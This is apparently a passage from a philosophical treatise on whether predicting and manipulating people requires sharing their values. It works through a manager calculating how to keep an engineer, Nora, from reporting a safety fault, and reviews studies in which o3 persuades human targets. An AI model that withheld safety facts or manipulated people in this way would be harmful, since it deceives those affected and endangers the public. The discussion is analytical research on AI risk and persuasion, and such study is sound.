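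These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The experimenters drew the aliens' paths, so there was no real chooser whose goals anyone could get right or wrong. The experiments show that an explicit calculation can reproduce how people read simple goals, at least in a maze, but they don't show how well it would predict somebody like Nora.

### Nora's choice in numbers

To apply the method to Nora, the manager puts weights in place of a goal. Say that she gives loyalty a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.9. Reporting the fault scores −1 on loyalty and +1 on safety, and silence scores the reverse. The value of each option to her is the sum of its scores multiplied by her weights:

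U(report) = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = 0.3

U(silence) = 0.6 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3

The noisy-choice rule turns these values into a probability:

P(report) = exp(β·U(report)) / [exp(β·U(report)) + exp(β·U(silence))]

With β = 2, this is 1.82 / (1.82 + 0.55), or about 0.77. The manager should expect her to report the fault, but shouldn't be very surprised if she doesn't.

He can estimate the weights from her past choices. Suppose he considers only two hypotheses and finds them equally plausible. Either she has the weights above, or she has them reversed, with 0.9 for loyalty and 0.6 for safety. Someone with the reversed weights would report with a probability of only 0.23. If Nora has faced two similar choices before and reported both times, Bayes' rule raises his confidence in the original weights from 0.5 to 0.92. Averaging over both hypotheses, he would now put the chance that she reports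 this fault at 0.72. If she kept reporting faults, that figure would approach 0.77.

Now he can ask what different pieces of news would do. Suppose that he is sure of the original weights, and that Nora could come to believe reporting would do half as much for safety, or half as much harm to her colleagues, as she thought.

| What Nora believes | Loyalty score of reporting | Safety score of reporting | P(report) |
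|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes now | −1 | +1 | 0.77 |
| The safety effect is half as large | −1 | +0.5 | 0.35 |
| The harm to colleagues is half as large | −0.5 | +1 | 0.92 |
| Both | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.65 |

Silence always has the opposite scores. If the manager wants to keep her quiet, he should tell her that the fault is less dangerous than she feared and hide from her that one of the colleagues has found another job.

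The manager uses his own goals only after the calculation, when he looks for the lowest number in the last column. A safety inspector who wanted Nora to speak up could use the same table and look for the highest number. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could also use the table, if Nora's actions affected how many it could make.

The calculation is crude. Doubling both weights and halving β would give exactly the same predictions, so the manager can't tell from her choices whether she cares a great deal and chooses erratically or cares less and chooses steadily. This hardly matters for his purposes. A more serious problem is that the rule treats every departure from her best option as random, when many human errors are systematic. People ask a higher price for a mug once they own it, and someone using a simple model would conclude that they had come to like it better. But a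 modeler can add a term for ownership once someone has measured the effect. The students who tried to imagine owning the mug had no such term to add, and they mispredicted their own price.

### Whether the calculation is itself deliberation

One might object that this calculation of Nora's choice weighs loyalty against safety and comes out in favor of reporting, which is the kind of evaluation a detached model should avoid. Simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anything wet, but simulating someone adding three numbers requires adding them. If choosing is like adding in this respect, a program that computes what Nora would choose has already deliberated, and the model contains a simulation of her.

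Baker and colleagues set out to formalize a theory of mind, and one of them, Saxe, had previously argued against simulation theory, but they say their model makes sense on either account. An observer might be applying a theory of how rational agents plan, or she might be running her own planning process in reverse to find the goal that would have led her to act as the other person did. They propose to test this by measuring how observers plan their own actions and checking whether that predicts how they interpret other people's actions.

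The objection is partly right. Any model that predicts Nora well across many changes of circumstance must contain something that responds to her reasons roughly as she does. That part of the model arguably has a thin capacity to evaluate. An engineer could copy that part, connect it to a machine's controls and get a machine that acted on Nora's values. So a defender of detached models can't claim that they do no weighing at all.

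But it doesn't follow that the modeler has weighed anything for itself. The figures 0.6 and 0.9 are Nora's. The program might rank silence higher if it used somebody else's figures, and it couldn't rank the options without any. The 0.77 is a forecast, not a recommendation to report the fault, and the manager can respond by trying to lower it.

The arithmetic also leaves out that Nora is deciding what her weights should be. This matters little if her past choices show that her weights hardly change. But suppose she lies awake and comes to think that a colleague's kindness in a bad year gives him no claim on her silence. The manager would then need a model of how thinking changes weights. He could treat some of this as a regularity if people who sleep on such decisions tend to move toward safety. But to predict which argument will persuade her, his model would have to tell good arguments from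 bad ones by her standards, including arguments that nobody has put to her before, so it would have to contain much more than a list of her values.

### Where the considerations come from

The table works only because somebody had already decided that Nora's choice was about loyalty and safety, and had scored reporting the fault on each. A human manager would know this from his own sense of what matters, so the model seems to depend on the capacity it is supposed to do without.

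Baker and colleagues likewise gave their models the aliens' costs, such as the cost of each step, along with the kinds of goals an alien could have. The kinds of goals allowed made a large difference to the results. The model that allowed only a single fixed goal, with no stops on the way, had a correlation of −0.03 with people's judgments in the prediction experiment. It had the same data as the successful model but could not represent what the alien's trips had in common.

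The gaps would be harder to spot in Nora's case. Nothing in the formula shows that it matters whether her colleague still needs a reference, and if the argument from relevance is right, nobody could list in advance everything that might matter.

One answer is that a machine could use a list without being able to supply it, just as a sailor can steer by a chart without being able to survey a coast. People with ordinary moral sensibilities could build the model for the machine. But then those people would have done the evaluating, and the machine would be unable to handle anything the model didn't cover.

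It would be better for the machine to learn the considerations itself. Baker and colleagues took a small step in this direction by calculating how well each of their models explained all the movements in an experiment together. In every experiment, the model that explained the movements best also best matched people's judgments. Data can therefore help to choose between kinds of goals, although here the researchers had supplied all the kinds. They also point out that some modelers don't assume rationality, and instead use many observed actions to estimate what people with a given goal tend to do. Learned predictors such as Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, rely on data much more. Whether learning can supply the considerations as well as the weights is an empirical question, and if it can, this objection fails.

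### The collapse debate

Daniel Dennett suspected that simulations of people are really theories, whereas critics of detached models suspect that a theory of a person contains a simulation. Dennett wrote in 1987 that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics he knows. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. If it isn't, simulation theory turns out to be a version of theory-theory.

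Heal and Goldman replied that people are much more like each other than they are like bridges. A person needs a theory to imagine being a bridge because nothing in him works like one, whereas the manager's decision-making works like Nora's. In *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994), the philosopher Martin Davies quotes Goldman's two conditions for simulation without theory. The simulator's initial states must be the same as the other person's or relevantly similar, and so must the process that operates on them. The simulator will then reach the same result as the other person without knowing how the process works.

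The philosopher Frank Jackson, in *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999), argued that this reply also relies on a theory. A manager who relies on his similarity to Nora has to assume that it exists, presumably because he accepts a general principle that human beings are psychologically alike, and that principle is a piece of psychological theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible answer. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without any knowledge of chemistry. In the same way, simulation might work because people are alike, whether or not they believe that they are. According to Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, many simulation theorists accept that they need such a principle. This concession does little to weaken their view, because knowing that Nora is much like him doesn't tell the manager what she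 will do until he has worked out what he would do.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, saw a more serious threat in the idea of tacit knowledge. On Davies's account, you tacitly know a theory if each of its propositions corresponds to a separate element inside you, and these elements produce your conclusions in the pattern that the propositions would. If you carried a spare heart around, you could predict other people's heart rates by giving it the right inputs. Its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a group of your predictions, just as separate axioms in a theory of the heart would. On Davies's account, you would then have a tacit theory of the heart just because you had a heart to experiment on. A spare mind would be a tacit theory of minds for the same reason, and so would your own mind when you ran it offline. Robins concludes that every version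 of simulation theory collapses into theory-theory.

If that is right, theory-theory is correct, but that doesn't help anyone who hopes to predict Nora without weighing ends. The separate mind that Yudkowsky thinks an AI could run would count as a theory of Nora, but it would still weigh loyalty against safety. Stich and Nichols think it is pointless to ask whether theory-theory or simulation theory is correct, because there is no natural boundary between them. They would rather ask which processes people use, and that seems to be the right question about machines too.

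Heal avoids the problem by asking how people's abilities are related instead of what mechanism they use. According to her idea of co-cognition, people may know some general psychology, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but they have to think through particular beliefs and desires to work out what those will lead to. The scores in Nora's table fit this description, since the manager would arrive at them by thinking about brakes and jobs.

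A machine would also have to know about brakes and jobs, but this is factual knowledge, and it doesn't include how much weight Nora gives to each end. In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft argues that simulating someone's reasoning about facts runs little risk of collapsing into theory, but that simulating practical reasoning runs a very great risk if practical reasoning is Humean, as there are compelling reasons to think it is. On the Humean view, people act from desires together with beliefs about how to satisfy them, and beliefs alone don't motivate anyone. This might matter because the manager can follow Nora's reasoning about the brake simply by thinking about the brake. If her choice also depends on what she happens to want most, he has to bring in a fact about her psychology, which is the sort of fact that theories of mind are about.

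In answering Dennett, Heal and Goldman conceded that a system needs a theory to simulate something radically unlike itself. They had in mind people simulating bridges, but the same must hold for a machine simulating a person. A machine that made decisions in a completely different way from us couldn't predict Nora by running its own decision-making on pretend inputs, so it would need a theory of her. Even by its defenders' account, then, simulation theory implies at most that predictors that work as we do must share our capacity to evaluate ends, not that every predictor must.

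Even given this concession, a good enough theory may not exist. Heal suggests that there may be no humanly knowable theory of thinking detailed enough for specific predictions. She points out that theory-theorists have to credit small children with tacitly knowing how to handle relevance and exceptions, which nobody has managed to explain in an explicit theory. But she doesn't try to prove that no such theory exists, and her claim is about how ordinary people think about each other. It is also limited to humanly knowable theories, so there could still be one too large for any person to grasp. Without an adequate theory of any size, a machine very unlike us couldn't predict choices like Nora's in depth. Even with one, it might have to build a copy of Nora and see what the copy decides.

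## The view that one can weigh another's ends without being moved by them

Even if predicting Nora requires actually weighing her reasons, the manager may be able to follow them to the conclusion that she should report the fault and still look for a way to keep her quiet.

Lawyers do something similar when they work out the other side's strongest case in order to defeat it. Simulation theorists have proposed an explanation of how people keep another person's ends separate from their own, and psychologists have tested how well people do this. Some moral philosophers doubt that people could do it when the ends are moral.

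### Running a decision offline

De Vignemont and Mercier's *Under influence* (2013) divides an offline simulation into four steps: selecting the inputs, running one's ordinary decision-making on them, getting an output, and attributing that output to the other person. The inputs include the facts of Nora's situation and the beliefs and desires the manager pretends to have.

For the simulation to be useful, he has to keep his own desires out of the inputs wherever they differ from hers, or he will predict what he would do himself. He also has to keep the output from guiding his own conduct, or he will end up phoning to report the brake. Goldman uses the word "quarantine" for keeping one's own beliefs and desires out of a simulation, and De Vignemont and Mercier extend it to keeping the pretend ones in. Goldman also says that the pretend states really are the simulator's own, but that the simulator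 can tag them as belonging to somebody else.

Keeping one's own desires out of a prediction about someone else takes effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists think people start by assuming that others share their outlook, and adjust when they notice a difference. Someone trying to predict an acquaintance's vote may find candidate A the obvious choice. She may then remember things he has said and how he dresses, and try to take on the outlook behind them, as an actor takes on a part. From that outlook she may choose candidate B, without changing her own vote.

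People can be good at acting as if they don't know something they know. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed adults the solution to a game (the positions of the ships in Battleship or the hidden word in Hangman) and had them play as if they had never seen it. Across two experiments with 1,001 people, the pretenders needed about as many guesses as players who hadn't seen the solution, and uncertainty affected the timing of their guesses in much the same way. Other people couldn't tell that they were pretending, although a statistical analysis found signs of overacting. But the pretenders were only setting aside a fact, which may be easier than setting aside something they care about.

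### Leaks in both directions

When quarantine fails at the input stage, people make an egocentric error, attributing one of their own beliefs or desires to somebody else. Business experts, for example, can fail to discount what they know when they predict the earnings forecasts of people who know less. In an experiment by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues, adults hid an object in a bag without the experimenter's knowledge. The experimenter then asked them to move objects around a grid. When her description fitted the hidden object better than a visible one, they often reached for the bag, although she couldn't have meant what was in it.

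Goldman counts such errors as evidence for simulation theory. De Vignemont and Mercier are less sure, because Keysar's participants may simply have matched the description to an object without thinking about the experimenter's mind. A theory-theorist could also say that it is often sensible to assume that other people think as we do.

An egocentric error about ends would hurt the manager. If he would never risk a friend's job for strangers, he may assume that Nora won't either, and fail to act before she reports the fault. A manipulator who wants accurate predictions therefore has good reason to keep his own values out of them.

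In the opposite failure, which de Vignemont and Mercier call an altercentric error, a simulated belief or desire affects what the predictor does. A manager who makes this error has read Nora correctly and goes wrong only afterward. He might forget that the desire was hers and treat it as his own. Something like this happens in emotional contagion, when people catch someone else's anxiety without noticing where it came from. Or he might know that the desire is hers and still act on it, as a soldier who thinks a night attack is a bad idea goes ahead because his officer thinks otherwise.

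The evidence that beliefs leak in this way is weak. In a study by Dana Samson and colleagues, people counted the discs on the walls of a virtual room that also contained a human figure. They were slower and made more mistakes when the figure could see fewer discs than they could, even when they were reporting their own view. But the extra mistakes disappeared in an experiment where participants never had to take the figure's view.

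Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*. A participant and another person watched an experimenter bury a ball in a long box of sand. The experimenter then moved the ball, sometimes without the other person's knowledge. If the other person's false belief affected where the participant searched, the participant should have searched too close to the ball's old location. In two studies, participants erred in that direction by only about 1 percent of the box's length, roughly a finger's width.

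The researchers suspected that participants' knowledge of the ball's true location was masking any effect of the other person's belief. In a third study, with 64 participants instead of 34, they told people that the ball had moved but not where it had gone, and the bias disappeared. Participants searched an average of 31.4 cm from the old place when the other person believed the ball was still there, and 28.3 cm from it when both knew it had moved. Leakage would have brought searches closer to the old place when the other person held the false belief. They were slightly farther away, a difference that could easily have been chance. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the results fit quarantine better than leakage, but they acknowledge that participants who were only told about the move may not have been convinced that the other person was mistaken.

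### Preferences that rub off

The manager has to model another person's ends without adopting them, and people seem to adopt others' preferences more readily than others' beliefs about a ball. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) asked 27 people to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The participants then made such choices for a partner, trying to pick what the partner would want, and were shown the partner's pick after each one. The partner was really a computer simulation with very different preferences. Participants learned these preferences quickly, and when they chose for themselves again, their own willingness to wait had moved toward the partner's.

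People who knew they were deciding for a computer shifted in much the same way, so a wish to fit in with others can't be the whole explanation. Another group saw the offers as dots on a graph and learned to sort them by position. They performed the same actions but didn't have to work out what anyone wanted, and their own preferences didn't change. Garvert and colleagues infer that the shift comes from simulating the other person's preferences.

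They also scanned people's brains during a version of the task. Neurons tend to respond less when they have just done the same work, so a weaker response suggests that two tasks use the same neurons. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, the neural activity for valuing an offer for oneself and for the new partner overlapped more as people learned. People with a larger increase in overlap also shifted their preferences further, with a correlation of 0.54. Garvert and colleagues conclude that this region computes what an offer is worth regardless of whom it is for. If they are right, the reuse that Hurley thought essential to simulation also lets another person's ends influence one's own preferences.

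*Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* describes similar shifts after people predicted others' gambles and moral choices. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, found a shift that cost people money. Their 200 participants received proposals for splitting a dollar, and refusing one left both sides with nothing. People rarely refuse a split that favors them. Half then practiced deciding for somebody who usually refused any unfair split, and the other half for somebody who usually refused only splits unfair to the recipient.

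Afterward, those who had practiced with the stricter person became more likely than the others to refuse low offers for themselves, by roughly 10 percentage points for 70 cents and 15 for 90. Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how participants had learned. In the best one, participants inferred how much the other person disliked each kind of unfairness, instead of learning a separate response to each offer. A manager who spends months working out what Nora cares about might likewise become a little more like her.

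But these experiments don't show that people have to be moved by another person's preferences to predict them well. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* reports that how much people's own preferences shifted was unrelated to how accurately they had learned the other person's. If being moved were part of understanding what somebody wants, one would expect the best predictors to shift the most.

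The shifts also seem to depend on whose preferences people are learning. In the same research, people clearly moved toward those more patient than themselves, but the evidence that they moved toward more impulsive people was weaker. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* likewise reports that people who watched others gamble moved further toward cautious gamblers than toward bold ones. People may be learning from examples that strike them as sensible, since merely losing track of whose preference was whose would not obviously produce this difference. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* describes one such process, in which people who are unsure of their own preferences treat other people's as data.

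Whether people are moved by considering another's ends may also depend on what they already want. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which reading about somebody trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. A meta-analysis found the evidence for this sort of "goal contagion" inconclusive. If the effect is real, a manager who has some concern for strangers but isn't sure how much it should count might be changed by imagining himself in Nora's position, while one who is certain that he wants silence would have less to learn from her.

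### Inverted commas and cruelty

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people who sincerely say they ought to do something commit themselves to doing it. But they can also use "ought" and "good" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people approve of without endorsing it. For example, "You ought to call on the new neighbors" may mean only that people in the area expect it, and the speaker can add that he finds the custom silly.

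The manager could make his whole forecast in this way. When he thinks that reporting the fault is "right," he means that Nora's standards require it. He can reason with such statements and conclude, for example, that reporting will seem less "disloyal" once her colleague has another job. He never has to approve of anything. However, Nora's standards are harder to find out than a local custom, because nobody has written them down. In a case new to both of them, he may have to decide what is right, as she would, before he has any verdict to put in inverted commas.

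In *The Nature of Sympathy*, first published in 1913, the German philosopher Max Scheler drew a similar distinction between grasping what another person feels and feeling sorry or glad about it. Novelists and actors must be good at grasping feelings, but they needn't share the ones they portray. Cruelty also depends on this ability. Scheler's cruel man senses his victim's pain, and his pleasure grows as he senses the pain growing. Someone who couldn't tell that others were suffering might do them terrible harm, but he couldn't enjoy their suffering.

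Scheler's example is a problem for the view that grasping another person's suffering must produce some wish to relieve it. The cruel man grasps the pain, and it moves him to cause more. But grasping that somebody is in pain is different from judging that one ought to stop it, and many philosophers think the judgment is what must motivate.

### Internalism and the amoralist

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it, though other motives may be stronger. Kant thought that recognizing a moral requirement could move a person without the help of any prior desire. Müller and Cannon read him as holding that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Modern Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard say that reasons motivate people insofar as they are rational, which allows that depression or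 exhaustion can leave people unable to care.

Michael Smith defends a similar claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that someone who judges that it is right for her to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He argues from cases in which good people change their minds. Suppose a woman plans to vote for the libertarians because she thinks it right, but a friend convinces her that she should vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, her motivation will change with her judgment. Smith thinks that people who deny internalism can explain this change only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of others, and that caring only about rightness as such would be a kind of fetish.

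David Brink, who rejects internalism, asks us to take seriously the amoralist, a person who recognizes moral considerations and remains unmoved. Internalists often reply that such a person is using moral words in Hare's inverted commas. Brink answers that we can imagine somebody who thinks the demands really are moral ones, not just what society calls moral, and who still asks why he should care. (Philosophers often look for real amoralists among people with psychopathy.)

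Smith compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her apply color words correctly. She can reliably say that a tomato is red, but people disagree about whether she is really making a color judgment. Smith thinks the amoralist likewise only appears to make moral judgments. This may be a good defense of internalism, but it also makes internalism much less of an obstacle to detached prediction. If the blind woman's device is good enough, she can predict what other people will call red whether or not her own statements count as color judgments. Similarly, a manager who only "tries to make" moral judgments could still predict Nora's very well.

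Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate anyone, but this doesn't make him an opponent of internalism. He also thought that moral judgments do move people, and concluded that they can't come from reason alone. The manager's belief that Nora thinks she should report the fault is an ordinary belief about another person, so on Hume's account it will lead him to do whatever serves his existing desires, such as hiding the news about her colleague's job.

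### Whose verdict it is

Internalism concerns a person's own sincere judgments, and it isn't clear that the manager needs to make any. "Nora thinks she ought to report the fault" is a judgment about her psychology. When he imagines being Nora and concludes "I ought to report it," he is no more committed than an actor who makes a promise on stage. He makes a moral judgment of his own only if he stops imagining being her and decides that she really ought to report the fault. Even that judgment is about what she should do, and he needs a further step to conclude that he shouldn't stop her.

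So an internalist can allow that people imagine others' moral verdicts without being moved by them. But some thinking can't be done only in imagination. If you predict a colleague's sum by adding the numbers yourself, you can't remain undecided about the answer. Heal's idea of co-cognition suggests that predicting Nora means thinking about the same subject matter as she does. If so, the manager who works out how much a smaller danger should count may also answer the question for himself.

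One reply is that a sum has the same answer whoever does it, while Nora's verdict depends on how much weight she gives to each end. The manager can use her weights and treat the result as hers. But this works only if he knows her weights. If he doesn't, he has to rely on his own sense of what matters, and unless he adjusts for this, his prediction of her verdict will also be his own verdict. The internalist can then say that the manager has some motive to act on it.

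The philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to think the motive comes even earlier. He argued in 1978 that nobody can fully share a virtuous person's view of a situation and yet see no reason to act as that person does. Someone who shares that view already sees the danger to the people in the lift as a reason to act, without a separate wish to protect them. If the manager has to see the danger this way to know how much it will matter to Nora, he can't be neutral about it while he works that out.

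This is the strongest objection to the view that one can weigh ends without being moved by them, but it doesn't apply equally to Nora's two ends. The colleague who covered for her through a bad year did nothing for the manager, so the manager can see her debt as a good reason for her to hesitate without having any such reason himself. But if the danger to strangers is a reason for Nora to act, it is presumably a reason for anyone who could help, including him. So if seeing a reason brings a motive with it, safety should move him more than loyalty.

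That pull might still make little difference. Internalists claim only that he will have some motive, and his salary and reputation give him opposing ones. The swindler who sells shares in a nonexistent mine may feel a twinge each time and sell them anyway. People can also take up a point of view briefly, as novelists do, whereas McDowell's claim is about people who fully share it. The experiments on preferences suggest that doing this may have a lasting effect, but the participants kept making accurate predictions without fully adopting the other person's values.

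The objection is weaker still against a machine that keeps a copy of Nora separate from whatever makes its own decisions. A human manager uses the same mind to model Nora and to make his or her own decisions. In the machine, the strangers' danger might move the copy, but the rest of the machine would need only the copy's decision.

### What a machine could consider and what it would accept

Müller and Cannon treat a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation as a possible way to rescue the standard argument for AI risk. They ask whether such a machine is possible, and also whether a superintelligence could have no motivation at all and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other strong motivations. Nora's manager, for example, might not care at all about the strangers and still work hard to protect the firm.

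They also point out that anyone who adds this assumption has to argue for it, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Asking for that argument is fair, since the case for risk would rest on a disputed claim about moral psychology. The demand is less of a problem for a machine that only predicts people, because such a machine needs no moral insight of its own. It has to know what Nora will conclude, and it can know that whether or not she is right.

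Häggström replies to their list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go program supposedly couldn't have, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. He calls a thought weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so all the thoughts on the list are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense, because intelligent agents avoid believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

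Whether the Go program would accept that keeping promises is better depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go," the claim is false when everything else is equal, and a clever program will reject it. Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the program's goal. The program could accept that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. It could then reply, "Yes, but so what," and go back to winning at Go.

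This distinction suits a machine that has to predict Nora. The machine must be able to consider the thought that the strangers' safety outweighs her colleagues' jobs, and know that she accepts it, but it need not accept it. It must, however, understand "outweighs" as she does. If the word could only mean "does more for my own goal," the machine would misread everything she said about right and wrong. It therefore needs a second sense for other people's value words, much like Hare's inverted commas. Häggström's distinction doesn't show how the machine would learn to apply that sense to new cases.

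Häggström accepts that the "so what" reply could fail, but only if three disputed claims are all true. The first is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second, which he calls moral cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. (Philosophers more often use that term for the view that moral judgments express beliefs.) The third is that knowing them would compel such an agent to act on them. This is a stronger internalism than Smith's, which allows for other motives and for irrationality. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

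Even if all three claims were true, the machine would be moved by the moral truth, which may differ from what Nora thinks. If she wrongly decided to keep silent to protect her colleagues, a machine that predicted this perfectly would have no motive to help her. If she rightly decided to report the fault, the machine would have a motive to let her, but only because she was right. Its skill at predicting her would matter only if it also helped the machine discover what was right.

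A predictor might also come to share people's values because of how it learned about them. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, accepts that an AI can know what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean without being motivated by them. But today's systems learn these concepts from human writing early in training, before developers shape their behavior further, and Carlsmith thinks this makes the concepts more likely to structure the systems' motives. This is a claim about what training tends to do, so it could be true even if internalism is false. Researchers can test it by checking whether what a language model has learned about people's values affects its behavior.

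## The view that influence needs no grasp of a person's ends

The manager could use trial and error instead of working out the response before he acts, as he has always tried to do with Nora. Suppose he manages hundreds of engineers, many of whom have found a fault at some time. He reminds some of them about deadlines, hints to others about bonuses, and has a director send others a friendly note. He records who goes quiet and does more of whatever worked. After a few years he may be very good at keeping engineers quiet and still have no idea why the friendly notes work.

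Influence doesn't require a mind. Some orchids get male bees to pollinate them by looking and smelling like female bees. An orchid has no model of what bees want, but flowers that fooled more bees left more offspring. A machine might similarly learn to steer people from feedback on what works, without any model of why it works or what they value. If so, we couldn't infer from its skill at manipulating people whether it could weigh ends.

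### A game about what to leave out

In 2022, the psychologists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman described the ability that this view treats as dispensable, a planning theory of mind. Someone with this ability uses a causal model of another person's mental states to plan how to change them. The false-belief task doesn't test for it. A child can predict where Sally will look just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, and doesn't have to influence Sally.

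Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested theory of mind with a game in which a persuader exchanges messages with a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, the proposals concern language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the models' safety, their speed of development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of these. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five, and the persuader wins if the target chooses a particular proposal.

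Suppose the target cares equally about safety, speed and trust, and scores a proposal by adding a point for each one it raises and subtracting a point for each one it lowers. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A.

| What the target knows | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | +1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
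| Everything | +1 | +2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C if the persuader says too little and switches to B if the persuader says everything. To win, the persuader has to share only the two facts that matter to this target. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target likes and already knows, so a single well-chosen message can be enough. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find these things out, usually by asking.

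In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the best score on the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored every other kind of appeal. Guessing rarely works against it. The persuader needs two of the nine facts to come out and two others to stay hidden, so after n disclosures picked at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

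P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

This peaks at about 7.5 percent, at six disclosures. The researchers set a more generous chance threshold of 10 percent for the first experiment.

The machine persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It played about 200 games in each condition, and 124 people together played about as many. The second experiment had 152 participants, some of whom replaced the program as targets. The researchers assigned these targets a set of likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing well by those standards. In the third experiment, with 79 people, the targets had their own opinions, which a survey had measured beforehand. The table gives the percentage of games that each kind of persuader won.

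| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| People playing a role | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own views | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against the program, but it persuaded people about half the time. Its leads over human persuaders in that condition could be luck, but its leads in the revealed condition are too large for luck to explain.

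### Why people were easier to persuade

o3 played in much the same way whoever the target was, disclosing a lot and asking little. In one game against the program, it praised its proposal for bringing faster development and greater public trust, and only in its fourth message did it ask whether the target wanted those things. The target disliked both. Most people would probably have liked at least one of them, so the same opening might have gone well with a person.

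Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen given the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51 percent of the human targets, but the facts it gave them would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of games. So o3 wasn't winning by choosing facts that fitted what each person valued. The researchers conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind.

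The results for human persuaders support this too. They persuaded 34 percent of the role-players, and again the program would have given in only 2 percent of the time. They asked human targets an average of 1.6 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted, compared with the 6.1 they had asked the program. People evidently can plan around what a target knows and wants when they have to, but they mostly don't, and Nora's manager might not have to either.

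The human persuaders may not have ignored what their targets cared about, even if they asked no questions. A persuader could choose arguments he would have found convincing himself, relying on his own sense of what matters.

The human targets also gave in for less worrying reasons. Some volunteered what they wanted, such as by asking which option would do most for the environment. Others may have been obliging, since when two proposals scored the same, a person could agree to the persuader's choice without losing anything, while the program kept its initial choice. By the values they had been given, the role-players almost never chose worse than the program would have on the same information, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. o3 therefore won many games by getting people to agree to something harmless, whereas Nora's manager wants her to agree to something she has strong reasons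 to refuse.

In the third experiment, targets could also change what they cared about, and the researchers think persuaders probably caused this in some games. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. It could argue this without knowing how much the target cared about safety. But the argument would be pointless if the target didn't care about safety at all, so o3's success may depend on a general picture of what people tend to value.

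### What the failure against the program proves

o3's 6 percent doesn't show that it couldn't grasp the target's values. When it could see those values, it won 65 percent of games against the same program, so it could work out which facts would move somebody with a given set of likes and dislikes. What it failed to do was find the values out. The researchers themselves mention other possible causes, including trouble with planning several steps ahead, trouble keeping track of information, and a poor fit with a target that never helps a conversation along.

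An earlier paper by the same group suggests that not asking was a large part of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, which also did no better than chance in the hidden condition. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help, but showing it one perfectly played game first raised its success to 60 percent. When the rules made it choose explicitly on every turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80 percent of the games, although there were only 20 of them. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is part of having a model of another mind. That seems right, but a system that does well once it has to choose between disclosing and asking is not far from having the ability.

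One weakness of the games with human targets is that the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, since that person might have misunderstood the task. That left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. The 94 percent in the table comes from only 18 games. o3's lead over people in the revealed condition of the third experiment remains when the dropped games are included, but the difference between o3's results in the two conditions may not be real.

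Language models have also improved a great deal since o3, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the hidden condition on a newer one. The closest test, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), had models produce particular beliefs in fictional characters by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For instance, to make Olivia wrongly believe the clock is still in the cupboard, a model has to get her out of the room before moving the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

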